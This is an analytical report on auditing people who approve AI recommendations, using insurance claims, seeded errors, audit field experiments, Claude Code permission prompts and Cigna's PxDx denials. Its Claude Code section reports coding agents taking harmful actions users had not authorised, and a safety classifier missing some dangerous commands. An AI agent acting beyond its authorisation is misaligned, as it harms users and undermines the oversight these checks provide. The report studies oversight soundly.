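### Seeded errors

A random audit is an inefficient way to measure a reviewer's catch rate. Only 2% of the claims it draws contain a wrong recommendation, so with 20 audits a week, the insurer sees how Ana handled an error about once every two and a half weeks. It can test her far more often with seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong proposals added to the queue and withdrawn before they take effect.

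Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for years. X-ray machines project images of guns, bombs and knives onto pictures of real passengers' bags for the screener to spot. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) explains that managers at US airports must review each screener's results every month and send anyone below a target score for remedial training. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall short must also pass an image test before they return to work.

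Suppose the insurer gives each reviewer five seeded errors a week, or 65 over 13 weeks. If a reviewer catches a share p of m seeds, the standard error of her measured catch rate is

√(p(1 − p) / m)

For a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 65), or about 5 percentage points. Her measured rate will fall within 5 points of the true rate about two thirds of the time and within 10 points about 95% of the time. A test of this size easily distinguishes her from a colleague who catches 20%, but not from one who catches 75%. To test her on 65 wrong recommendations by random audit alone, the insurer would need to check about 3,250 of her claims, which would take more than three years at 20 a week.

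Seeds also give reviewers more reason to check. If 5 of 405 claims are seeds and only a proper check would catch 60% of them, any given claim has about a 0.74% chance of being a seed that requires a proper check (5/405 × 0.6).

| Method | Penalty needed, in checks | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit of 5% of approvals | 1,670 | 139 hours |
| Outcome audit of every approval | 83 | 7 hours |
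| Five seeded errors per reviewer a week | 135 | 11 hours |
| Process audit of 5%, detecting 60% of skipped checks and wrongly reporting 10% of proper ones | 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Process audit of 5%, detecting every skipped check | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

All this depends on the seeds being as hard to spot as real errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these projected images. The screeners judged that 34% either contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items lying loose in a tray and 8% for packed bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fake threats on average, but some of them may have done so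 by noticing that the images were fake.

An insurer could avoid obvious fakes by reusing old claims where the tool made a mistake that somebody eventually found. These mistakes are still likely to be easier to spot than average, because the hardest ones were never noticed. The airports' practice of reviewing test images is worth copying. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may replace an image with a harder one if nearly every screener finds it, and may reconsider whether an image is unrealistically difficult if screeners often miss it.

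Testing programmes also need upkeep and some independence. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no results from these projected images in 2013, partly because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software and the TSA had turned the tests off. In a separate programme that had people try to carry forbidden items through checkpoints, the TSA concluded that pass rates had probably been higher than screeners' real performance, and it hired a contractor to run independent tests. An insurer should likewise not let managers who want a good score choose the seeded cases.

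### Do seeds make reviewers more alert?

Seeded errors might also reduce the low-prevalence effect by making errors less rare. Becker and colleagues tested this with students looking for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and were followed by feedback, students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

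But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how many of the extra displays contained it, with little sign of any benefit for a target that never appeared in them. If all the insurer's seeds involve lapsed policies, its reviewers may get better at noticing lapsed policies but not burst pipes. Feedback wasn't essential, but it improved accuracy and seemed particularly useful for targets that seldom appeared in the extra displays.

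*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports less encouraging results. The study added test images to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and compared one person working this way with the Australian system of two readers per mammogram. In the more realistic experiment, people found more of the simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms. They seemed readier to say "yes", with no convincing improvement in their ability to tell a tumour from a harmless spot. The study was small, with seven pairs of initial readers in the two-reader condition, but a claims office would have good reason to worry about the same result, because only 2% of the tool's recommendations are wrong.

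Five seeds a week are too few to have much of either effect. In the experiment with Ts and Ls, one display in six was a test, whereas only one claim in 81 would be a seed at the insurer, raising the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to just 3.2%. The insurer can use these seeds to measure how well people check, but changing what people expect to see would take many more, and reviewers would spend much of their week on made-up claims.

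### When a seed goes wrong

In January 2010, Slovak border police hid explosives in the luggage of unwitting passengers at Poprad airport to test sniffer dogs. A dog found the explosives in one man's bag. According to the Slovak interior ministry's account in The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, the handler removed one batch, was called away to another job, and forgot to go back for the second. The man flew to Dublin with 90 grams of explosive in his bag. DW's *Security botch-up* (2010) reported that the chief of the border police apologised and stepped down.

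The dog passed the test, but the withdrawal procedure failed because it relied on a busy person's memory. A similar failure at the insurer would send a fake denial to a real customer or a fake payment out of the bank. In the radiology study, Evans and colleagues used a safer method. They gave the inserted mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from any official interpretation. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report then learned that the case was a test. The insurer could similarly invent customers and block their claims from the payment and letter systems before any reviewer sees them. It should not alter the recommendation on a real customer's claim, because that person would be waiting for the answer.

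Seeds can also damage trust. Reviewers who discover a secret test may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, and they may start to treat odd recommendations as tests instead of reporting them. If all ten reviewers noticed a strange burst-pipe denial and each assumed it was a seed, a real fault in the tool would continue longer than it would have without any testing.

The insurer can avoid most of this by telling reviewers that it uses seeds and revealing each one as soon as the reviewer has decided. Any odd recommendation that the software doesn't identify as a test is then real and worth reporting. The radiologists had agreed to take part in their study, yet none reported recognising an inserted case, so people can know about testing without being able to spot the tests. Airport screeners have said that the fake threats make their work more engaging, according to research that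 Becker and colleagues cite.

Some tests are harder to justify to staff. One option the ICO suggests is a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which an organisation gives a reviewer deliberately misleading information after she disagrees with the AI. Unlike ordinary seeds, this could show whether she gives way when she is right. But it also briefly punishes her for doing what the insurer wants, and she may be slower to disagree next time.

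### When the number of claims grows

In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, Matthew Arthurs, who has managed large programmes in regulated industries, argues that sampling breaks down as AI increases the volume of work. He imagines an insurer whose output grows from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while its review team stays the same size. The share its team reviews falls from 10% to 5%, but the insurer can still point to a documented process.

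Whether this matters depends on what the insurer wants from the sample. The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on how many decisions auditors examine, and very little on the total number made. In Arthurs's example, the number examined rises from 100 to 250. The figures below use the claims tool's 2% error rate, with 1.6% of decisions still wrong after approval, and include a case in which the auditors can examine only the original 100.

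| Decisions a week | Audit rate | Decisions audited | Standard error of the error rate | Penalty needed to make checking pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1.3 points | 69 hours |
| 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 0.8 points | 139 hours |
| 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 1.3 points | 347 hours |

If approvals have grown fivefold, an insurer that halves its audit rate may still estimate its overall error rate more precisely than before. But each approval is half as likely to be audited, so the penalty needed to deter a skipped check doubles. If the number of audits stays at 100, the estimate is as precise as before, but the insurer loses four fifths of the deterrent. The number of customers who receive a wrong decision has also grown fivefold, regardless of how the insurer samples approvals.

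Arthurs is right that no single percentage suits every kind of decision. He recommends a baseline that reflects the risk, with more scrutiny after events such as a change to the model, a spike in overrides or a run of complaints. The extra scrutiny helps because small samples often miss rare errors. If a new version of the tool starts to mishandle one claim in a thousand, and reviewers miss all of these errors, a weekly random audit of 200 claims will include at least one of them in only 18% of weeks. Auditing water-damage claims heavily for a month after the update would probably find the problem sooner.

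Growth also makes process audits more attractive, because they need a much smaller penalty at any given audit rate. But the insurer should first work out whether the reviewers can still do the checks. If its ten reviewers had to handle 20,000 claims a week instead of 4,000, each would have 72 seconds per claim in a 40-hour week. A process audit would then find skipped checks almost everywhere, whatever the penalty.

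## Do random audits with consequences change how people work?

In the audit calculations, a reviewer checks a claim only when skipping the check would leave her worse off than doing it. Only some real employees behave roughly like that. There seems to be no published trial of random audits on people who approve AI output, so the evidence comes from telephone fundraising, road building, pollution measurement and the moderation of Facebook posts.

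### Fundraisers who could invent pledges

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. The employees earned more when people agreed to give, so they had a reason to invent pledges. To discourage this, the company phoned back some of the supposed donors. During the experiment, it varied how many of the suspicious pledges it reported to its call centres, which made cheating look more or less risky. Neither the employees nor their immediate supervisors knew about the experiment.

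A significant share of the fundraisers behaved like what economists call "rational cheaters" and cheated more when the company seemed to notice less. But a substantial share did not react. Those who cheated more tended to think that the company was unfair and didn't care about its staff.

The company could not randomly assign these opinions, so it is unclear whether resentment makes people more willing to cheat or people inclined to cheat find more to resent. Either way, an insurer shouldn't expect all ten of its reviewers to respond to audits. Suppose six of them catch 80% of the tool's errors with or without audits, while the other four glance at files and catch 20%. The team misses about 35 of the 80 errors a week. If audits bring those four up to 80%, the team misses 16. If the four carry on as before, the insurer has paid for audits that changed nobody's behaviour, though it has learned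 which reviewers miss the most errors.

The fundraisers judged their risk from the cases that came back to them. An insurer that rechecked 5% of approvals every week could therefore accidentally weaken its audits by sending the findings only to a committee.

### Auditing every village road

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested a much larger increase in auditing in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically about $8,800. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. In 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly examine their project and read out the findings at an open village meeting.

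To measure how much money had disappeared, engineers dug sample holes to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the finished roads contained, and collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody is stealing.

| Spending on | Missing with a 4% chance of audit | Missing with a certain audit |
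|---|---|---|
| Main items in the road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| The same, plus culverts, retaining walls and other extras | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Road materials only | 24.0% | 16.2% |
| Unskilled road labour only | 31.2% | 23.1% |

Olken estimates the overall reduction at about eight percentage points, or some 30% of what went missing in the other villages. One of his calculations for the road alone gives a reduction of only 4.8 points, which is not statistically significant. The separate reductions for materials and labour are not significant either. The exact levels also depend on how well the test roads captured normal losses.

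Most of the villages had not yet been audited when the engineers measured their roads. The effect in those villages did not differ significantly from the effect in villages that had already been audited once, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

Even in villages that were certain of an audit, almost 20% of spending was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were poor paperwork: half of the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, 38% had not followed the purchasing rules, and 17% lacked receipts. A missing receipt for cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone stole the cement. Prosecutions of village officials were rare.

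Officials also seem to have favoured cheating that was hard to detect. The prices they reported were close to market prices with or without the extra audits. They overstated quantities instead, presumably because checking the price of gravel is easier than digging up a road to measure how much was used.

The auditors also didn't ask who had worked on the project. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. These are big increases, since only about 30% of households had such a job. Olken suggests that officials replaced some of the theft with favours to their families, though they might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. He leans towards favours, partly because relatives were more likely to get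 the better-paid skilled jobs, but he doesn't claim to have settled the question.

Claims reviewers also have duties that audits don't cover. If auditors look only at individual decisions, Ana might read every invoice but stop emailing anyone about the strange burst-pipe denials, because auditors won't check whether she reported a pattern. The insurer would catch more individual errors but take longer to fix the tool that produces them.

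Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and attendance rose by about 40%. The missing share of total spending hardly changed. The invitations alone reduced missing wages by between 14 and 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall. Olken tentatively suggests that workers came to protect their own pay, whereas the benefit of protecting materials such as gravel was spread over everyone who used the road. A typical village had about 2,500 adults, any of whom could leave the checking of materials to someone else. When a problem was no particular person's responsibility, an auditor with a duty to check was more effective than higher attendance at meetings.

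### Who audits the auditors?

An audit's reliability depends on the auditor's incentives to tell the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must commission an environmental audit every year, and each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant costs roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently reporting some measurements they hadn't taken.

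In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change these incentives for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

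Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance.

Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution when someone other than the factory chose them, paid them and checked their work. The improvement therefore can't have come only from attracting more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep finding work despite the occasional repeat visit.

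An insurer could easily recreate the old Gujarat system with in-house auditors. If they report to the head of claims, and her bonus depends on a low error rate, they will soon realize that she doesn't want them to find errors. Auditors who expect to return to the claims team next year also have a reason to be lenient with Ana. To follow the reformed system, the insurer would assign claims to auditors at random, pay the auditors from outside the claims budget, and have an outsider repeat some of the audits.

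Repeating an auditor's work reveals less about the auditor for insurance claims than for pollution. Any chimney reading an auditor reports can differ from the engineer's, so every repeat visit provides evidence about the auditor. Most insurance claims, however, are correct. Suppose the insurer's auditors examine 200 approvals a week, of which about 1% are wrong, and an outsider re-examines 40 of them. The outsider will see a wrong approval about once every two and a half weeks, and an auditor who passes everything unread will agree with the outsider about 99% of the time.

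The insurer would therefore need to test its auditors, as well as its reviewers, with seeded errors. If it slipped ten invented approvals with known mistakes into the 200, an auditor who passes everything would miss all ten in the first week.

Someone must also check the outside auditor, and each checker could need another. In Gujarat, the engineers who repeated the readings came from institutions that could not audit these factories, so they had little business to lose by being strict. Duflo and colleagues still warn that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors over a period longer than the study's two years.

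### When the right answer is whatever the auditor thinks

Facebook's contractors have audited content moderators on a large scale. The moderators' job resembles claims review in that they make one quick decision after another under detailed rules. Auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions and turned the results into an accuracy score. Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, reported that moderators at one contractor, Cognizant, could lose their jobs if their score fell below 95 out of 100.

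According to Fox News, moderators had to be right on 95% to 98% of more than 1,000 posts a week. Business Insider India, citing documents seen by *The Verge*, reported that Cognizant's Florida site never consistently reached its 98% target and usually averaged about 92%. The rules may be too hard to apply, the training too short, or the target unrealistic, since laziness is unlikely to explain why a whole site keeps missing its target.

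Chance also has a large effect on scores like these. Suppose auditors check 50 of a moderator's decisions each week and would agree with 97% of all her decisions. In about 19% of weeks, or roughly ten times a year, they will dispute three or more of the 50 and she will score 94% or lower, even though the quality of her work hasn't changed. A weaker colleague, with whom auditors would agree 92% of the time, will score above 95% in nearly a quarter of weeks. An employer who fires people after one bad week will lose some good moderators and keep some poor ones.

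Such a score measures agreement with the auditor. For a clear-cut post, this amounts to being right. But two careful people can apply the same rule to a joke that might be a threat and reach different answers, and the moderator's job depends on guessing the auditor's answer. If both misread the rule in the same way, the decision is scored as correct.

Before scoring anyone, the insurer could measure how often auditors disagree by having two of them decide the same 200 claims without conferring. If they disagree on 4% of the claims, an equally good reviewer will score about 96%, and she can reach 98% only by learning how her particular auditor decides. In burst-pipe claims, for example, she might learn that one auditor always calls corrosion gradual damage. The disputed claims would be more useful as evidence that the policy wording is unclear than as errors counted against reviewers, so the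 insurer could leave them out of individual scores.

An accuracy target would also fail at the insurer because a reviewer who approved every recommendation without reading it would, on average, meet the 98% target that the Florida moderators kept missing.

### What should follow from a bad audit?

These audit experiments offer some clues about which consequence works best, but they can't establish it because none of them randomly varied the consequence while keeping the audits the same.

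Feedback is the mildest consequence, and expecting it was enough to restore checking in Cymek's pairs. In Indonesia, theft fell even though the usual punishment was embarrassment in front of the neighbours. Talking to Ana privately is gentler than a public reading or a disciplinary hearing, and it also tells her what she missed.

Retraining makes sense when a reviewer lacks knowledge, which may be why people missed so many of the harder errors in the greenhouse-gas reports. It would help a reviewer who read the plumber's invoice but didn't know that a sudden break is covered. A reviewer who never opened the invoice will learn little about the work from a course on plumbing, though losing an afternoon to it may discourage her from skipping invoices.

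The evidence is best for pay. When Duflo and colleagues introduced bonuses for accuracy in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the ordinary group. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the rest 52,500. The timing of the jump fits well with an effect of the bonuses, but they began for everyone in the reformed group at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of it.

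*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a field experiment at another call centre, with more than 80 workers and more than 6,500 calls to donors. It reports that paying workers for their performance relative to colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage. Gujarat's bonus also ranked auditors against one another, but they worked for separate firms and had little chance to spoil each other's readings. The insurer's ten reviewers share an office. If only the top three earn a bonus, Ana gains when Ben misses an invoice, and she has a reason not to mention that the tool keeps getting burst pipes wrong. Paying a bonus to every reviewer who reaches a fixed catch rate avoids this problem.

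An employer can also take away the right to approve. The insurer could send Ana's approvals to a colleague until she catches enough seeded errors, just as the airports make weak screeners pass a test before they return to work. This protects customers immediately, which a fine or a warning does not. It deters carelessness only if people want to keep the right, and a reviewer who would move to easier work on the same salary might be glad to lose it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that better pay may have made auditors more careful because they had more to lose if the regulator excluded them.

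Fear of losing a job can make audits more effective. Olken found the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. His estimates imply that only about 6% of spending would go missing in audited villages of that kind, compared with almost 20% in audited villages generally. This comparison is between different villages, which may have differed in other ways. A village head who steals from a road project is also a clearer case for removal than a reviewer who misses a page. Dismissal is the hardest consequence for an employer to reverse if the auditor was wrong. Newton reports that dismissed workers at Cognizant regularly threatened to come back and hurt their former colleagues, and that one employee began carrying a concealed gun to work because he believed them.

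A consequence also has to follow reliably from what the audit finds. The factories in Gujarat responded to more honest audits by reducing pollution, but the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant's reading was above the limit but less than one and a half times as high, and in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, presumably because owners of moderately dirty plants knew that little would happen to them. Reviewers would reason the same way if their insurer recorded every skipped check but acted only on the ones that led to lawsuits.

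### How much of this applies to approving AI output?

The people in these studies mostly knew when they were cheating, as when a fundraiser invented a pledge or an official billed for missing gravel. A reviewer who approves a claim without reading it also knowingly does something wrong, though on a smaller scale, so audits should have some effect on her. But the experiments on rare targets suggest that fear of an audit may do little for a reviewer who reads the whole file without paying attention.

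The audit rate matters as well. Olken's eight-point reduction came from raising the chance of an audit from one in 25 to certainty. To match that, the insurer would have to re-examine all 4,000 claims a week, which would amount to having a second approver for every claim. His result is little evidence of the effect of going from no audits to 5%. Gujarat's repeat visits covered 20% of readings, and they came with better pay and a different employer. The call-centre experiment, in which many employees didn't respond to the monitoring, is the closest match because the company checked only some of a long stream of small decisions and the employees learned from experience how often it caught anyone.

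Reviewers will have much more experience of whether audits have consequences than village officials did. An official who builds one road has to trust the auditors' letter, but Ana approves about 20,000 claims a year, so she will know by spring whether skipping a check ever has consequences. If the insurer announces a 5% audit and then falls behind, or files the findings and says nothing, she will adjust her checking to what actually happens.

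The insurer could run the missing trial. It might audit five reviewers at 10% and the other five at 2% for a quarter, tell each group its rate, and then swap the rates for the next quarter. With five seeded errors per reviewer a week, it would have 650 tests at each audit rate, enough to detect a difference in catch rates of roughly six to eight percentage points. Comparing each reviewer with herself would largely cancel out differences in skill.

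The test's weak point is that the reviewers talk to one another. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because he worried that officials in villages near an audited one would expect an audit too. For the same reason, an insurer with several offices would do better to set one audit rate per office, even though that would require many more reviewers to get a clear answer.

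## What can a review of approval patterns show?

A 5% audit covers only a few of a reviewer's claims, but the claims software can record details of every claim, such as when she opened the file, which pages she displayed and what she decided. Pattern review looks for habits in these records. It takes little work because nobody rereads the claims, but for the same reason most of the records can't show whether a particular decision was right.

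### Six measures

| Measure | Definition | What it can indicate | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of recommendations the reviewer approves | That she almost never rejects anything | Whether her approvals were right |
| Time per decision | Time between opening a claim and deciding it | That she decided too fast to have read the file | Whether she was reading during a longer time |
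| Share of evidence opened | Share of the relevant pages she displayed | That she skipped a page | Whether she took in the pages she displayed |
| Accuracy of rejections | Share of her rejections that were right | That she rejects carelessly or at random | How many errors she approved |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | Share of planted errors she rejects or corrects | How well she catches errors of the planted kinds | How she handles other kinds of error |
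| Drift over a shift | Change in any of these between the start and end of a shift | Possible fatigue or boredom | The cause, if later claims differ from earlier ones |

Records of how long a reviewer spent and which evidence they opened are much better for showing that a check didn't happen than that it did. If Ana never displayed page six, she can't have read the plumber's invoice there, but displaying it for a minute doesn't prove she read it.

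Averages can also hide important differences in how reviewers spend their time. Suppose Ana spends two minutes on each of 280 simple claims and 12 minutes on each of 120 complicated ones, for an average of five minutes. A colleague who spends exactly five minutes on every claim has the same average, but his record is odder, because a claim for a cracked phone screen shouldn't take as long as one for a house fire. The insurer would learn more by checking whether a reviewer spends more time on longer and more difficult files.

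Measuring the accuracy of rejections requires someone to decide each rejected claim again, which is practical because there are few of them. But a reviewer who rejects one glaring error a week and approves the other seven errors scores 100%. This measure is useful mainly alongside the catch rate, which falls when she lets errors through.

Drift is hard to measure for one person. With five seeded errors a week, a reviewer sees 65 in 13 weeks, or about 33 in each half of her shifts. If she normally catches 80%, the standard error of the difference in catch rate between the halves is about 10 percentage points, so only a drop of about 20 points would stand out. For all ten reviewers together, the standard error is about 3 points, so the insurer can detect an afternoon decline across the group well before it can detect one in any one reviewer.

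### Why a high approval rate proves little

The insurer's tool is wrong in 2% of cases. If neither rejects a correct recommendation, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the tool's recommendations and a reviewer who catches no errors would approve 100%. Their approval rates would differ by only two percentage points.

Real reviewers are closer together still. Someone who catches 80% of the errors rejects 1.6% of claims, and someone who catches 20% rejects 0.4%.

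| | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| Average rejections in a week | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Usual range in a week | 2 to 11 | 0 to 4 |
| Average rejections in 13 weeks | 83 | 21 |
| Usual range in 13 weeks | 65 to 101 | 12 to 30 |

The ranges cover about 95% of cases. A reviewer who rejects three claims in a week could easily be either of these people. After 13 weeks, chance is very unlikely to make one look like the other.

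Approval rates can mislead for reasons other than chance. The careless reviewer might also reject five correct recommendations a week, more or less at random. She would then average 6.6 rejections, about the same as her careful colleague, and her approval rate would look fine. Only about a quarter of her rejections would be right, so the insurer needs to check them.

Approval rates also depend on the mix of claims. Suppose Ben handles simple claims, on which the tool is wrong only 0.5% of the time. If he catches 80% of those errors, he rejects 0.4% of his claims and approves 99.6%, the same rate as the careless reviewer in the ordinary queue. Luck evens out over a quarter, but a longer record won't separate the two reviewers because Ben's claims stay easier. To tell them apart, the insurer would have to assign claims at random or compare reviewers only on the same kind of claim.

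### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, shows how little an approval rate reveals. By default, it originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the share at 97%.

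Users may have become less careful between the two reports, or the tool may have proposed fewer bad commands. The approval rates fit either explanation, and would also fit excellent reviewing if about 97% of the commands were fine.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. This suggests that they give some requests real scrutiny. But a plan has more in it to disagree with than a routine command, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

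Anthropic had to plant an error to find out what people would miss. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

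| | Blocked the dangerous command | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated classifier | 937 | 89.0% |
| Classifier only, human approved | 800 | 76.0% |
| Human only, classifier allowed | 6 | 0.6% |

The classifier, an AI model that judges whether each action is safe to run, missed 116 of the commands. The testers caught only six of those, or 5%, so adding them as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

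The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The insurer would want to look for this drift, though Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. Without randomisation, the people who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

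Anthropic was assessing its own product in a post announcing a change to it. The testers may have been less careful because the code wasn't their own, or more careful because they knew about the evaluation. The 89% also doesn't include the classifier's mistakes on harmless commands. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. The company also wrote in that post that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

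Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model rated 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those the classifier had supervised. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans let the classifier review actions by default instead of prompting the user for each one, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. In an update dated 22 October, the company said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps the following week. The tool returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review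 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

This changed the process rather than the people in it, and the pattern seems to justify that. When 86% of paid professionals approve a clearly dangerous command, looking for careless individuals makes little sense. The insurer can copy the solution only if it has a second tool that catches the first one's errors, and it would need to test that tool on burst pipes before relying on it.

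### 300,000 denials at Cigna

At Cigna, a large US health insurer, the time spent on each decision was striking. In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as making it necessary. When the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. When they don't, the software proposes a denial for a company doctor to sign off, so approving the proposal means refusing to pay.

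According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure, if right, is strong evidence that the doctors weren't reading files. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't see patient records at all. The figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Software is good at comparing two codes, and the former executive who built the system said that it found claims Cigna had a right to deny.

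Problems arise when the right decision depends on information outside the codes. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. After he appealed, it replied that his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals would be very weak evidence about the other denials.

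Cigna already reviewed its doctors' patterns in a way. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and a doctor who read every file would have looked slow.

Cigna called the press coverage inaccurate. It said that it used PxDx to review claims for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients had already received, and that doctors had no incentive to deny claims. It also said that it automatically paid 94% of the claims subject to this review, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all its claims.

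The 94% is an approval rate for the software, because no doctor looked at those claims. Judging the doctors would require knowing how often they refused to sign a denial the software proposed, and neither ProPublica nor Cigna gave that figure. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* (Becker's) reports Cigna's position that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and that no more than 50 arrive at a time.

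Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the system. Drozd rejected the reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He was ruling only on whether the patients' legal claim was plausible, not on whether it was true. He also dismissed their claim for wrongly denied benefits and removed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx.

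Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers called the 1.2-second average inaccurate. They said doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained by late August 2026 and both sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The plaintiffs proposed to ask in late October for permission to sue on behalf of a larger group, so no court has yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

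The argument over 1.2 seconds is partly about what the doctors were supposed to check. Time per decision means little until an organisation has decided what its reviewers must check. An average of one minute would be a warning sign at the claims insurer, where the five-minute check includes reading the file, but it would be more than enough if reviewers only had to confirm two codes.

### Telling doctors that they are unusual

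Two randomised trials tested the mildest way an organisation can act on a pattern, which is to tell people about it. Both involved Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and clinicians who prescribed far more of certain drugs than their peers.

*Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect* (Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues, 2016) reports a study of 1,518 people who prescribed, on average, about five times as many opioids, stimulants and similar drugs as others in their state and specialty. Medicare sent half of them a letter with text and graphs showing how unusual their prescribing was. The letters didn't detectably reduce prescribing over the next 90 days, and the study was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than 1.4%.

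The later trial concerned quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often prescribe for uses the clinical evidence doesn't support. *Reducing Overprescribing in Medicare Part D* (US Office of Evaluation Sciences, 2018) reports that doctors who received letters about their prescribing supplied 11.1% less of the drug over nine months than doctors who received a letter about an unrelated regulation. The researchers called the reductions "substantial and durable", according to MedPage Today's *Can 'Nudge' Letters Cut Overprescribing of Psych Meds?* (2019).

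| | Controlled substances | Quetiapine |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,518 | 5,055 |
| How unusual they were | Roughly the top 0.3% | Roughly the top 5% |
| Letters | One | A series |
| Mention of a review | None | Said that their prescribing was under review |
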